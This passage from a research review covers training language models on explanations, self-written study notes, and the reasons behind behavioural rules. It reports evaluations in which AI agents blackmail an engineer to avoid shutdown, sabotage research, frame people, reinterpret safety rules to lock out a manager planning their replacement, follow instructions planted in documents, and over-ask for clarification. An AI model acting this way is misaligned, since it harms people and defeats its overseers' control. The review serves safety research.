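| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple reading puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Simple reading puzzles | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct explanations did better than wrong ones in three rows and worse in three. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the overlapping events, correct explanations scored 82.0% and wrong ones 79.3%, but training on answers alone scored slightly higher than both.

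These results show that correct explanations don't reliably help, but they are weaker evidence that wrong ones are harmless. On the first two sets of questions, models trained to cite the wrong fact still cited the right one between 44% and 74% of the time, so their explanations were often half correct. On the reading puzzles, where these models never cited the right fact, Llama scored 8 points lower with wrong explanations than with correct ones, while Qwen scored about a point higher.

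A solution can contain correct steps even if its final answer is wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained Gemma-2-2B on a stronger model's solutions to school word problems, using only those with wrong final answers. Gemma then scored 40%, compared with 38% after training on solutions with right answers and 29% after training on human-written ones. The researchers read ten wrong-answer solutions and ten right-answer ones. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor faults, and four of the right-answer ones were fundamentally flawed.

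They then had the stronger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these into the training data for competition mathematics:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 12%. Fluent nonsense from the same source harmed performance in proportion to the amount, but it should have helped if explanations worked only by adding tokens or preventing memorisation. This result is probably the clearest evidence that models learn from the content of explanations, at least in mathematics.

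Style also matters. Training on human-written solutions worked poorly even though they were correct, and Chandra and colleagues think this is because their wording was unlike the model's own. When they had a model paraphrase those solutions without changing the mathematics, a larger Gemma model's accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training set. Comparing good and bad explanations can therefore mislead if they also differ in style.

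Explanations that reach the right answer in the wrong way can also do harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on reasoning written with the answer in view lowers accuracy in mathematics, an effect that Su and colleagues suspected in the dementia study. Most of the harm came from chains of thought that stated the answer within their first fifth, although differences in problem difficulty account for part of that.

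### Whether larger models use the content

All of these training experiments used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, and some of the most surprising results come from models trained only on mazes. A large model has already learned a great deal of language and mathematics, so it may gain less from meaningless text and more from a good argument. None of these studies trained a frontier model on swapped explanations. The closest evidence is about what larger models use when they answer, not what they learn in training.

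Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether extra tokens help by themselves, as the extra-computation account predicts. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then compared short and long replies that followed the same plan. On competition mathematics, the longer replies were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for 13 reasoning models trained independently by different developers. The exception was a family of models trained on DeepSeek R1's output, whose longer replies were 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer replies did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of the result rather than restatement. In a separate test with the numbers hidden, meaningless filler recovered none of the benefit of fuller working.

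In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave models of 32 to 671 billion weights altered versions of their own chains of thought and made them answer immediately. Shuffling the lines hardly affected accuracy in mathematics and science, but lowered it by 7 to 10 points in programming for two of the three models. Replacing the words with random ones from the same chain reduced accuracy in mathematics from 78–91% to 0–3%. So the models needed the right content, but it mostly didn't matter what order the lines were in.

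Part of the benefit comes from copying, since a finished chain of thought usually contains the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 91% of the mathematics problems right when it could see the full chain of thought, and 4% when it had none. When the researchers hid only the answer, it still got 73% right, so it must have been using the rest of the working too.

Results for explanations placed in a prompt are similar. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that swapping explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects, while explanations from a different kind of task consistently lowered accuracy.

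### Right answers with invalid working

A model can use the content of its working even when some of that content is wrong. Puduppully and colleagues checked the solutions of their best model, which had trained only on correct working. Invalid working accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of those invalid solutions had no errors in format or arithmetic but used a quantity that the problem didn't call for. Such a step can still give the right number if two quantities happen to be equal.

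Rewarding right answers can widen this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the traces. For the model trained on the less orderly mazes with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. For the other model trained with correct traces, that share stayed near 98% on familiar mazes, so the decline isn't inevitable.

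In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) generalise from results like these. They accept that writing tokens before an answer improves it, but argue that those tokens need not mean to the model what they seem to mean to a reader. For example, they see no reason to think a model has had a sudden realisation when it writes "aha". Their argument covers raw chains of thought, not explanations that a model writes afterwards for a reader.

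The experiments show that working can be useful even when it is invalid, so a right answer doesn't mean the steps before it were valid. But thoroughly false working did harm in mathematics, and unrelated working was useless on long word problems, so the experiments don't show that the meaning of the steps is generally irrelevant.

Text that trains a model well may also be unpleasant to read. In the second part of their study, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of explanation for the questions about overlapping events: DeepSeek R1's long chains of thought, summaries of those chains, explanations based on them, and the short two-part explanations from the earlier experiment. R1's chains of thought gave the highest accuracy for all but one model, and the two-part explanations gave the lowest.

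The researchers then showed 100 people five examples each, and each person saw only one kind of text. People rated the two-part explanations 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, and R1's chains of thought 3.31. They rated the mental demand of reading the two-part explanations at 2.31, and that of reading R1's text at 4.65.

These ratings measure how clear the text seemed. Nobody had to predict the model's next answer or spot a mistake, so the study can't show which kind of explanation would help an overseer most. Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for readers separately from the text used in training. A developer who does that will need separate evidence that the readers' version is useful, since the gain in accuracy came from the training text.

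## Does a model learn a text better by writing about it?

In most experiments on training with explanations, another model writes the explanations for questions whose answers are already known. A model can also study like a student explaining a textbook to themselves with only the textbook to work from. It writes notes, questions, paraphrases or implications about a document, then trains on them. Researchers then ask it about the document without showing it the text, so it has to rely on what it stored in its weights during training.

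### The reversal curse

Training on the document alone often works badly. One reason is that a model can learn a fact only in the order the text states it, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it supplied the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences began with the name instead, the model couldn't get from the description to the name, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but they all kept the same order, so the extra wordings didn't help.

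The failure makes sense because training on a sentence of the form "A is B" lowers −log p(B | A), which does not reward a higher p(A | B). The model can do the logic, since it easily reverses a fact when the sentence is in its prompt, but it doesn't do so during training.

A model can therefore supply the missing direction itself, if it writes about the document while it can still see it. Suppose the document introduces a film director:

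| Training text | What becomes more probable |
|---|---|
| Original: "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" | The film, given the name |
| Paraphrase: "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" | The film, given the name |
| Implication: "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" | The name, given the film |

After training on the implication, the model should be able to name the film's director. The implication adds no information, but it puts the fact in a form the model can use.

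*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a multiple-choice version of the invented-people test, plain fine-tuning scored near zero on reversed questions, because the model always chose names that had followed a description in training. Adding model-written rephrasings and reversals to the training data brought the score close to perfect. Adding inferences also helped with syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". However, the prompt for the rephrasings included examples of reversals, so the researchers had already identified the missing form. A model studying an ordinary document has to write its rephrasings without being told which forms later questions will need.

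The reversal curse persists. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found near-zero success in a model with 1 billion weights, and raised it to 50% by changing the training data. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the remedies all expose the model to both directions. Even when a remedy works, the model may store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports signs of this in models that could answer in both directions.

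The reversal curse is weaker when the training texts contain many related facts. In that setting, Lampinen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has another way to infer that eagles are birds.

### Many ways of studying the same document

When it's unclear which forms of a text a model will need, the model could write many different ones. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or quizzing itself. It then applied each strategy separately, and the researchers trained a model on the results.

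They compared this method, Active Reading, with simpler ones, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words, so Active Reading's advantage over paraphrasing can't come from having more text. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Training | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Company filings, looking up facts | Company filings, all questions |
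|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| None, but documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model did almost as well from memory as an untrained copy did with the documents in front of it. On the full set of questions about company filings, many of which need calculation or reasoning, it was far behind. Active Reading seems better at teaching a model facts than at teaching it to reason with them.

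Covering more of the answers doesn't seem to explain Active Reading's success. When Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions, the question-and-answer texts covered the most answers but produced worse results. Active Reading's texts were more varied, whereas paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document. The researchers think variety explains the success, but they didn't vary it independently of the study strategies. Since those strategies included paraphrasing as well as explaining, the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

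Using a more capable model to write the texts didn't help. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3% when trained on its own texts and 62.3% when trained on texts from a 70-billion-weight model. Both figures come from a version of Active Reading in which the prompt for writing the texts described the kind of test to expect. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more easily from text closer to what it has already learned. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that a stronger writer didn't make the texts more varied, but giving each rewrite a narrower focus did.

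### When paraphrasing beats explaining

A model can also practise writing study material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that learns which texts are useful to train on. It works like this:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a passage and writes five alternative lists of its implications.
2. The researchers fine-tune separate copies of the model on each list and test them on questions about the passage, which the copies can't see.
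3. They fine-tune the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best score.

The researchers did this for two rounds of 50 passages each, then tested the model on 200 new ones. Without any study, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning on the passage alone raised that only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7% before the two rounds of practice and 47.0% after them. Adding implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised it to 46.3%.

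Those results make a good case for implications, but the paper's appendix also tests other kinds of text:

| Text added to the passage | Before practice | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

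Just asking the model for a long list of implications worked better than two rounds of practice at writing ordinary lists. Before practice, plain rewriting did as well as a long list, and after practice it did better than any other method. So on this test, most of the gain from implications could have come from seeing the material again in more words.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) left the original passage out of the training data to separate the effect of the model's own text from that of repeated exposure to the passage. Before practice, training on implications gave a score of 20.3%, and training on rewrites gave 50.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with SEAL's, because the researchers used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a different grader. But the gap between the two kinds of text is much wider than in SEAL, probably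 because a list of implications can omit details that a rewrite preserves.

Cheong and colleagues also let the model write its own study instructions. Without examples, it settled on metaphors, "if–then" statements and paradoxes, and never scored above 29%. Given examples of good and bad instructions from SEAL, it combined paraphrases with implications and peaked at 45.1%, still below plain rewriting. In both versions, its instructions soon became nearly identical to one another. Metaphors were a poor replacement for the text for this model, though they may help a student who has the textbook open.

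### Questions about consequences

The questions in these SEAL experiments are mostly about details stated in the passage, so they test retention more than transfer. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, instead tested whether a model could work out the consequences of a text. They wrote 75 fictional news items and five multiple-choice questions about each. One item reports that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The model has to apply the definition, not just memorise it, to get 28.

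The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers that the models had written about the news. They call this system-2 fine-tuning, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Every method used 1,024 short conversations per news item. For a model with 14 billion weights, paraphrases were ineffective, but implications and question-and-answer pairs brought large improvements. Question-and-answer pairs worked best. With them, the larger models did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as when they had the news in their prompts.

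This is better evidence that explanatory text adds something beyond paraphrase. Paraphrases may be enough for questions about what a text states, but questions about what follows from it may require practice at drawing conclusions. That fits the 1994 study, in which pupils' gains from explaining were clear on questions that the passage didn't answer directly.

But some of the difference could come from practice with the test's format. The question-and-answer method's training answers included step-by-step reasoning, and the test instructions were also to reason before choosing an option. Models trained on paraphrases had practised only replies to requests such as "Tell me more about addiplication".

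Park and colleagues found that the benefit almost disappeared if each training conversation gave the news item before the question. The model could already use the news to predict the answer, so the loss, −log p(answer | question, news), was low and training changed the model little. They call this contextual shadowing. It suggests that a model should have the document in context when it writes its notes, but not when it is trained on them. It may also help explain why models learn so little from ordinary textbooks, which often define a concept and then use it on the same page.

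Learning one document can also interfere with what a model learned from earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on a series of passages, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell.

### What a model chooses to study

A student can concentrate on what they find confusing. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Study Reconsidered* that models writing their own questions tend to concentrate instead on what stands out on the page. They had models write thousands of questions and other exercises about three collections of documents, then traced which parts of the text each exercise drew on. The exercises eventually covered 76–94% of the text, but most of that coverage came early, and later exercises kept returning to the same places. Exercises written under different instructions often drew on the same passages too.

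Adding the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above an unremarkable paragraph raised the share of questions about it from 25% to 36%. Badly cleaned web pages were a bigger problem. When the researchers scattered blocks of meaningless web code through the documents, 53% to 85% of the questions were about the code, depending on the collection. Assigning each question to a sentence reduced that share to between 17% and 53%, but it risks missing connections between sentences.

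Some of the exercises had no basis in the text. On one collection, these made up 13% of the exercises for a model with 4 billion weights and 12% for a model eight times as large.

The answers can also be unreliable, because a model may follow text in the document that reads like an instruction instead of answering the question, and its output then becomes training material. Six models followed such text in 88% of cases on average. In one test where the instruction conflicted with the task, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights followed it 26% of the time, and one with 32 billion weights followed it 95% of the time. Removing suspicious sentences beforehand cut the average to 13%, although a filter that looks for familiar wording could miss instructions that are worded differently.

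Alimaskina and colleagues examined the study material but not the models trained on it, so they didn't measure how much harm these faults do. Their results still show that a developer can't assume a model will cover a document evenly or write only what the document supports.

One way to limit the damage is to keep the notes as text instead of training the model on them. *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning* (Fu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes notes about a set of documents, rereads the documents to fill gaps, and then consults both when it answers. It did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, including ordinary document search, though part of its improvement came from practice tasks with known answers rather than from self-directed study. An overseer can also read and correct such notes, which is much harder to do with weights.

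### Learning by teaching

People who teach something often learn it better themselves, especially if they prepared to teach it. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, tried to get a similar benefit for models. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model solves a mathematics problem 256 times. Each solution goes into the prompt of a weaker "student" model as a worked example, and the student then takes an exam on three versions of the problem with different numbers. It takes the exam three times, so each solution earns a score s out of nine. The teacher's final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total:

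S(a) = Σ sᵢ, over all solutions i that end in answer a

Suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. A majority vote would choose 12. But if students get two questions right after reading each solution that ends in 12, and seven right after reading each one that ends in 15, the answer 12 scores 6 × 2 = 12 and the answer 15 scores 4 × 7 = 28, so the teacher answers 15. The method assumes that a sound solution is easier to apply to a similar problem than a flawed one.

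With GPT-4o as the teacher and GPT-4o mini as the student, accuracy on 181 problems was 87.8% for a single answer, 91.7% for a majority vote and 96.7% for the teaching method. The teaching method solved nine more problems than the majority vote. A small Llama model that taught itself improved much more, from 64.6% with a majority vote to 82.9% with the teaching method.

The comparison with majority voting slightly favors the method, because the researchers needed the correct answers to the exam questions to score them. They also found that the method helped only when they had exam problems similar to the original one, so it would be hard to use on a new research question or on a patient whose case resembles no earlier one.

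The teacher in this experiment learns nothing lasting, and the gain comes from seeing which explanations work for someone else rather than from composing them, much as a nurse using teach-back finds out whether an instruction was clear. In another version, Ning and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to prefer solutions that had earned high exam scores. This worked better than training it to prefer solutions with correct answers, which suggests that how well an explanation teaches can be a useful training signal.

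Nobody seems to have followed this up directly with newer models. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) studied a related exchange, where a teacher model comments on a student's wrong answer and the student tries again. Much of the student's improvement came from having another attempt, and its own feedback was not consistently better than a generic request to retry. The study measured what students gained, not teachers, but experiments on learning by teaching also need a comparison with retrying alone, because a teacher that improves over several rounds may only be benefiting from more tries.

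## Does teaching a model the reasons for a rule make it behave better?

Developers often train models to behave well by fine-tuning them on conversations in which an assistant does the right thing. On ordinary tasks, adding explanations to the training examples helped some models and hurt others. Teaching good behaviour raises a further problem, because each example usually fits several principles.

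Suppose every training conversation shows a user asking the assistant to alter a safety log and the assistant declining. The model could learn the intended lesson, which is not to do serious wrong in pursuit of a goal. But it could also learn only to leave records alone, or to refuse improper requests. All these lessons produce the same refusals, so fine-tuning on those refusals doesn't determine which one the model learns. The difference matters if the model later runs a company's email and finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down. No user has made an improper request and there is no record to alter, so only the lesson about serious wrongdoing would keep the model from threatening the engineer.

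Models can also generalize from their training in unexpected ways. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model on simple statements of support for sports teams, one on "coastal" teams and the other on "southern" teams. When asked to rate its support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, the original model almost always answered 9, while both copies occasionally answered 1. For support of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, the original answered 5, while both copies often answered 0. Since the two copies shifted in the same direction as each other on both questions, they can't simply have picked up the politics of each region's fans.

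If examples leave the lesson open, an explanation might settle it.

### Different lessons from the same examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether teaching a model the reasons for a rule makes it behave better. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In model spec midtraining, the developer generates varied documents that discuss the spec and trains the model on them, then fine-tunes it on examples of good conduct. The documents are meant to teach the model how it should behave and why, and the examples are meant to teach it to behave that way.

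The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to valuing American products. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

The copy that had learned about affordability then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies trained on the same cheese conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents. The conversations also contributed, since models trained only on the documents expressed the values less consistently.

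This is good evidence that reasons can steer what a model learns from examples. The method worked for either value and would presumably work for a bad one too, so the quality of the reasons matters a great deal.

### Right choices with and without reasons

Anthropic needed training that carries over to new situations. In 2025, it reported tests of AI agents, which are models that act by using tools such as email, in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly. In one dilemma, some models that were about to be shut down blackmailed the employee in charge of the shutdown after discovering that he was having an affair.

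Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no use of tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had left a gap, and they first tried to fill it by generating dilemmas very similar to those used to test the model. They collected Claude's responses and kept about 10,000 in which an automated judge confirmed that Claude had not taken the unethical option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses lowered its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, which is a small improvement given how closely the training resembled the test.

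The researchers then had Claude write responses with extra instructions in its prompt, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted those instructions before training. They again kept only the responses that made the right choice. These responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on the best set of them lowered misconduct to about 3%. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 responses in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

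Kutasov and colleagues call this added material "reasoning", but they mean the explanation Claude gives the user for its choice. They switched off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude writes a separate chain of thought, in all of this training data.

In their most efficient training set, the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, saying that the decision belongs to the grid's operators, executives and perhaps regulators. It suggests allowing quick automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and requiring approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the power supply.

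| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, right choice only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more discussion of values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

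The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct than the models trained on near-copies. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In the terms Mayer uses for students, near-copies improved performance on familiar problems without much transfer. They also made the blackmail test less useful, because a low score was no longer good evidence of how the model behaved in other situations.

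### What the better responses changed

Both sets of responses contained only right choices, so something besides the choice itself must have caused the drop from 15% to 3%, but not necessarily the explanations in the responses. The added instructions told Claude to be honest, follow established rules and defer to people, so its responses probably differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them.

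The plainer responses also gave reasons, so the comparison is between a little ethical explanation and a lot of it, and the explanations differ in content as well as amount. In one plainer response, Claude plays an AI that inspects fishing boats and could sabotage a rival system, and it explains that vessel safety comes before speed and that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a response written with the added instructions, Claude considers altering performance data. It explains that this would be falsification, acknowledges that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

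The advice data has the same problem. Claude first drafted each reply with instructions to follow the constitution, and a new instance of Claude then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, not much better than with no training. Leaving out a separate step that improved the users' questions made little difference, and the rate was 2%.

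The drafts were already replies to people with ethical problems, and they probably contained plenty of explanation. If so, explained advice does little good by itself, and the benefit depends on what the advice and the explanation contain. A rewrite can change the recommendation, values, tone and reasons at once. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need to cut each rewritten reply down to its recommendation and train another model on the result. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

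Some of the improvement may also come from what the model writes during the test. In the published excerpts, Claude weighs its options in writing before it acts. Before the additional training, it calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" and argues that its goal justifies it. After training on advice, it goes through five options, rejects blackmail as a misuse of private information, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. If this text affects the choice, it works as a chain of thought, and part of what the model learned is to write a better one. (Whether a model's stated reasons actually drive its choices is a separate question.)

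Another limitation is that the tests use invented situations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories tend to go. On one test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training could therefore reduce misbehavior on these tests by changing what kind of story the model expects. That would be an improvement if the same expectations affect its behavior in actual work, but these tests can't establish that they do.

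### Learning the principles from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the constitution itself, using generated blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss it. Models learned its contents better from these documents than from question-and-answer conversations with the same information. The researchers suspect that models mostly learn facts from documents during their initial training, and that conversations on an unfamiliar topic may teach a model that the assistant makes things up about that topic.

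Training on a large set of such documents, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (This experiment started from a different model, so the 65% isn't comparable with the 22% in the table.) The stories describe the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, and few of them involve anything like blackmail. But the researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

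Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which is some evidence that they hadn't just memorised it. But their answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so a model can apparently learn Claude's values without fully adopting them. The gains survived a later round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for whole replies.

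Li and colleagues tested their version of this idea on two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters each. Their spec dealt directly with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being replaced can distort judgement, why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the argument that the end justifies the means, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might help it accept its own replacement. Each example of good conduct was a conversation with one question and one reply. In the test, the model ran a company's email, learned from the messages that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

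Midtraining followed by fine-tuning lowered the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone lowered it nearly as much. The test scenarios differed from the example conversations, so the models had learned something that transferred, though the spec itself discussed the temptation they would face in the test.

#### Compared with deliberative alignment

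The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. It trains a model to reason about a written safety policy in its chain of thought before replying. The developer shows the policy to the model that generates the training examples but removes it from those examples before training, so the trained model has to remember what the policy requires. In midtraining, by contrast, the model learns the reasons from documents and doesn't have to write them out for each example.

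Fine-tuning on conversations with chains of thought left misconduct at 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Qwen3-32B. Midtraining reduced misconduct further on both models, even when the example conversations contained no chains of thought. Li and colleagues suggest that leaving them out could help oversight, because training a model on what its reasoning should look like may make its chain of thought less useful for monitoring it. But they copied only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method, and didn't test the reinforcement learning that follows.

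The advantage of midtraining also depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples to do as well as it did after fine-tuning on chains of thought alone, not counting the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. With enough examples, fine-tuning on chains of thought alone caught up for this model, and both methods brought misconduct so close to zero that the test couldn't distinguish between them. Midtraining might still produce better behaviour in harder situations, or it might just reach the same result with fewer examples.

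### Are reasons better than more rules?

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues tests the effect of reasons most directly. They wrote three versions of a spec around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and the third added many detailed subrules. The explained and detailed versions were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training data. This design tests whether a model benefits from the reasons or just from having more guidance, which the comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* leaves open.

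Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct below the level for the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one particular fault, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. This is when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model with a rule about protecting company data might cite it as grounds for locking out the manager who plans to replace it. Policy misuse occurred at these rates:

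| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

It makes sense that explanations would help most here. A rule about company data can be read as permission to lock someone out, but it is hard to read it that way if you know the rule exists to keep the company's managers in control. On Qwen3-32B, though, explanations and subrules differ by only two percentage points.

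A different set of subrules might also have done better, because subrules help only in the situations their writers thought of. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of values, and it may be impossible to do so completely, since explaining why a rule exists means naming something the rule protects. The experiment does show that, for the same amount of text, describing what a rule protects can work better than spelling out more cases. All three specs included rules, so it doesn't show that developers can do without them.

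### Results from other developers

Anthropic researchers worked on both studies, so tests by other groups are valuable. Google DeepMind adapted the methods to Gemini 3 Flash and reported the work in an informal research update. The researchers generated documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits, along with conversations in which it showed them, mostly by giving advice on difficult problems. They then tested the model in situations unlike its training. In one test, it acted as a therapist while another model played a client who pressed it to endorse delusions. In others, it had incentives to break constraints, its autonomy was threatened, or an auditor tried to provoke lapses over five turns.

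Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning, and general ability stayed about the same. This shows that the methods can work on another company's model. However, the researchers didn't compare training with and without reasons, so the results don't replicate the claim about reasons. They suspect that a description of traits works better when it also explains how to balance one trait against another, but they base this on early failures rather than a controlled test.

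For weeks, the team couldn't get midtraining to work, and it often damaged the model's general abilities. Such damage can look like good behaviour. A model that can no longer use its email tool can't send a threat, so it would appear restrained in a careless test.

Knowledge of the traits also came before the behaviour. The early midtrained models could name the traits more accurately but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Similarly, the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define a rhyme scheme and then fail to use it. An overseer who asks a model about its principles could easily overestimate how well it will follow them.

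In another early attempt, the researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but none showed the model when not to ask, so it learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The researchers now have a language model check batches of the training data for habits that recur too often. Like Kutasov and colleagues, they found that critiquing and rewriting responses was the most important step, and they recommend using the best available model for it.

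OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained it on 230,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, about AIs that make good choices. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. They trained a second copy of the model on documents about AIs that make bad choices, and gave a third copy no such documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training, without any safety training.

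As expected, the copy that had read about good AIs gave the best answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, and the copy that had read about bad AIs gave the worst. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, although the copy that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail test. The copy that had read about bad AIs did better on one measure of concern for human welfare. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

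This doesn't refute the midtraining results, because OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs instead of explaining the model's own principles, and no fine-tuning on good conduct followed. Li and colleagues found that midtraining worked much better with such fine-tuning. OpenAI's result is harder to reconcile with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that fictional stories helped even when the only later training was on generic conversations. The two studies used different models, stories and later training, so we can't tell which of these changed the outcome.

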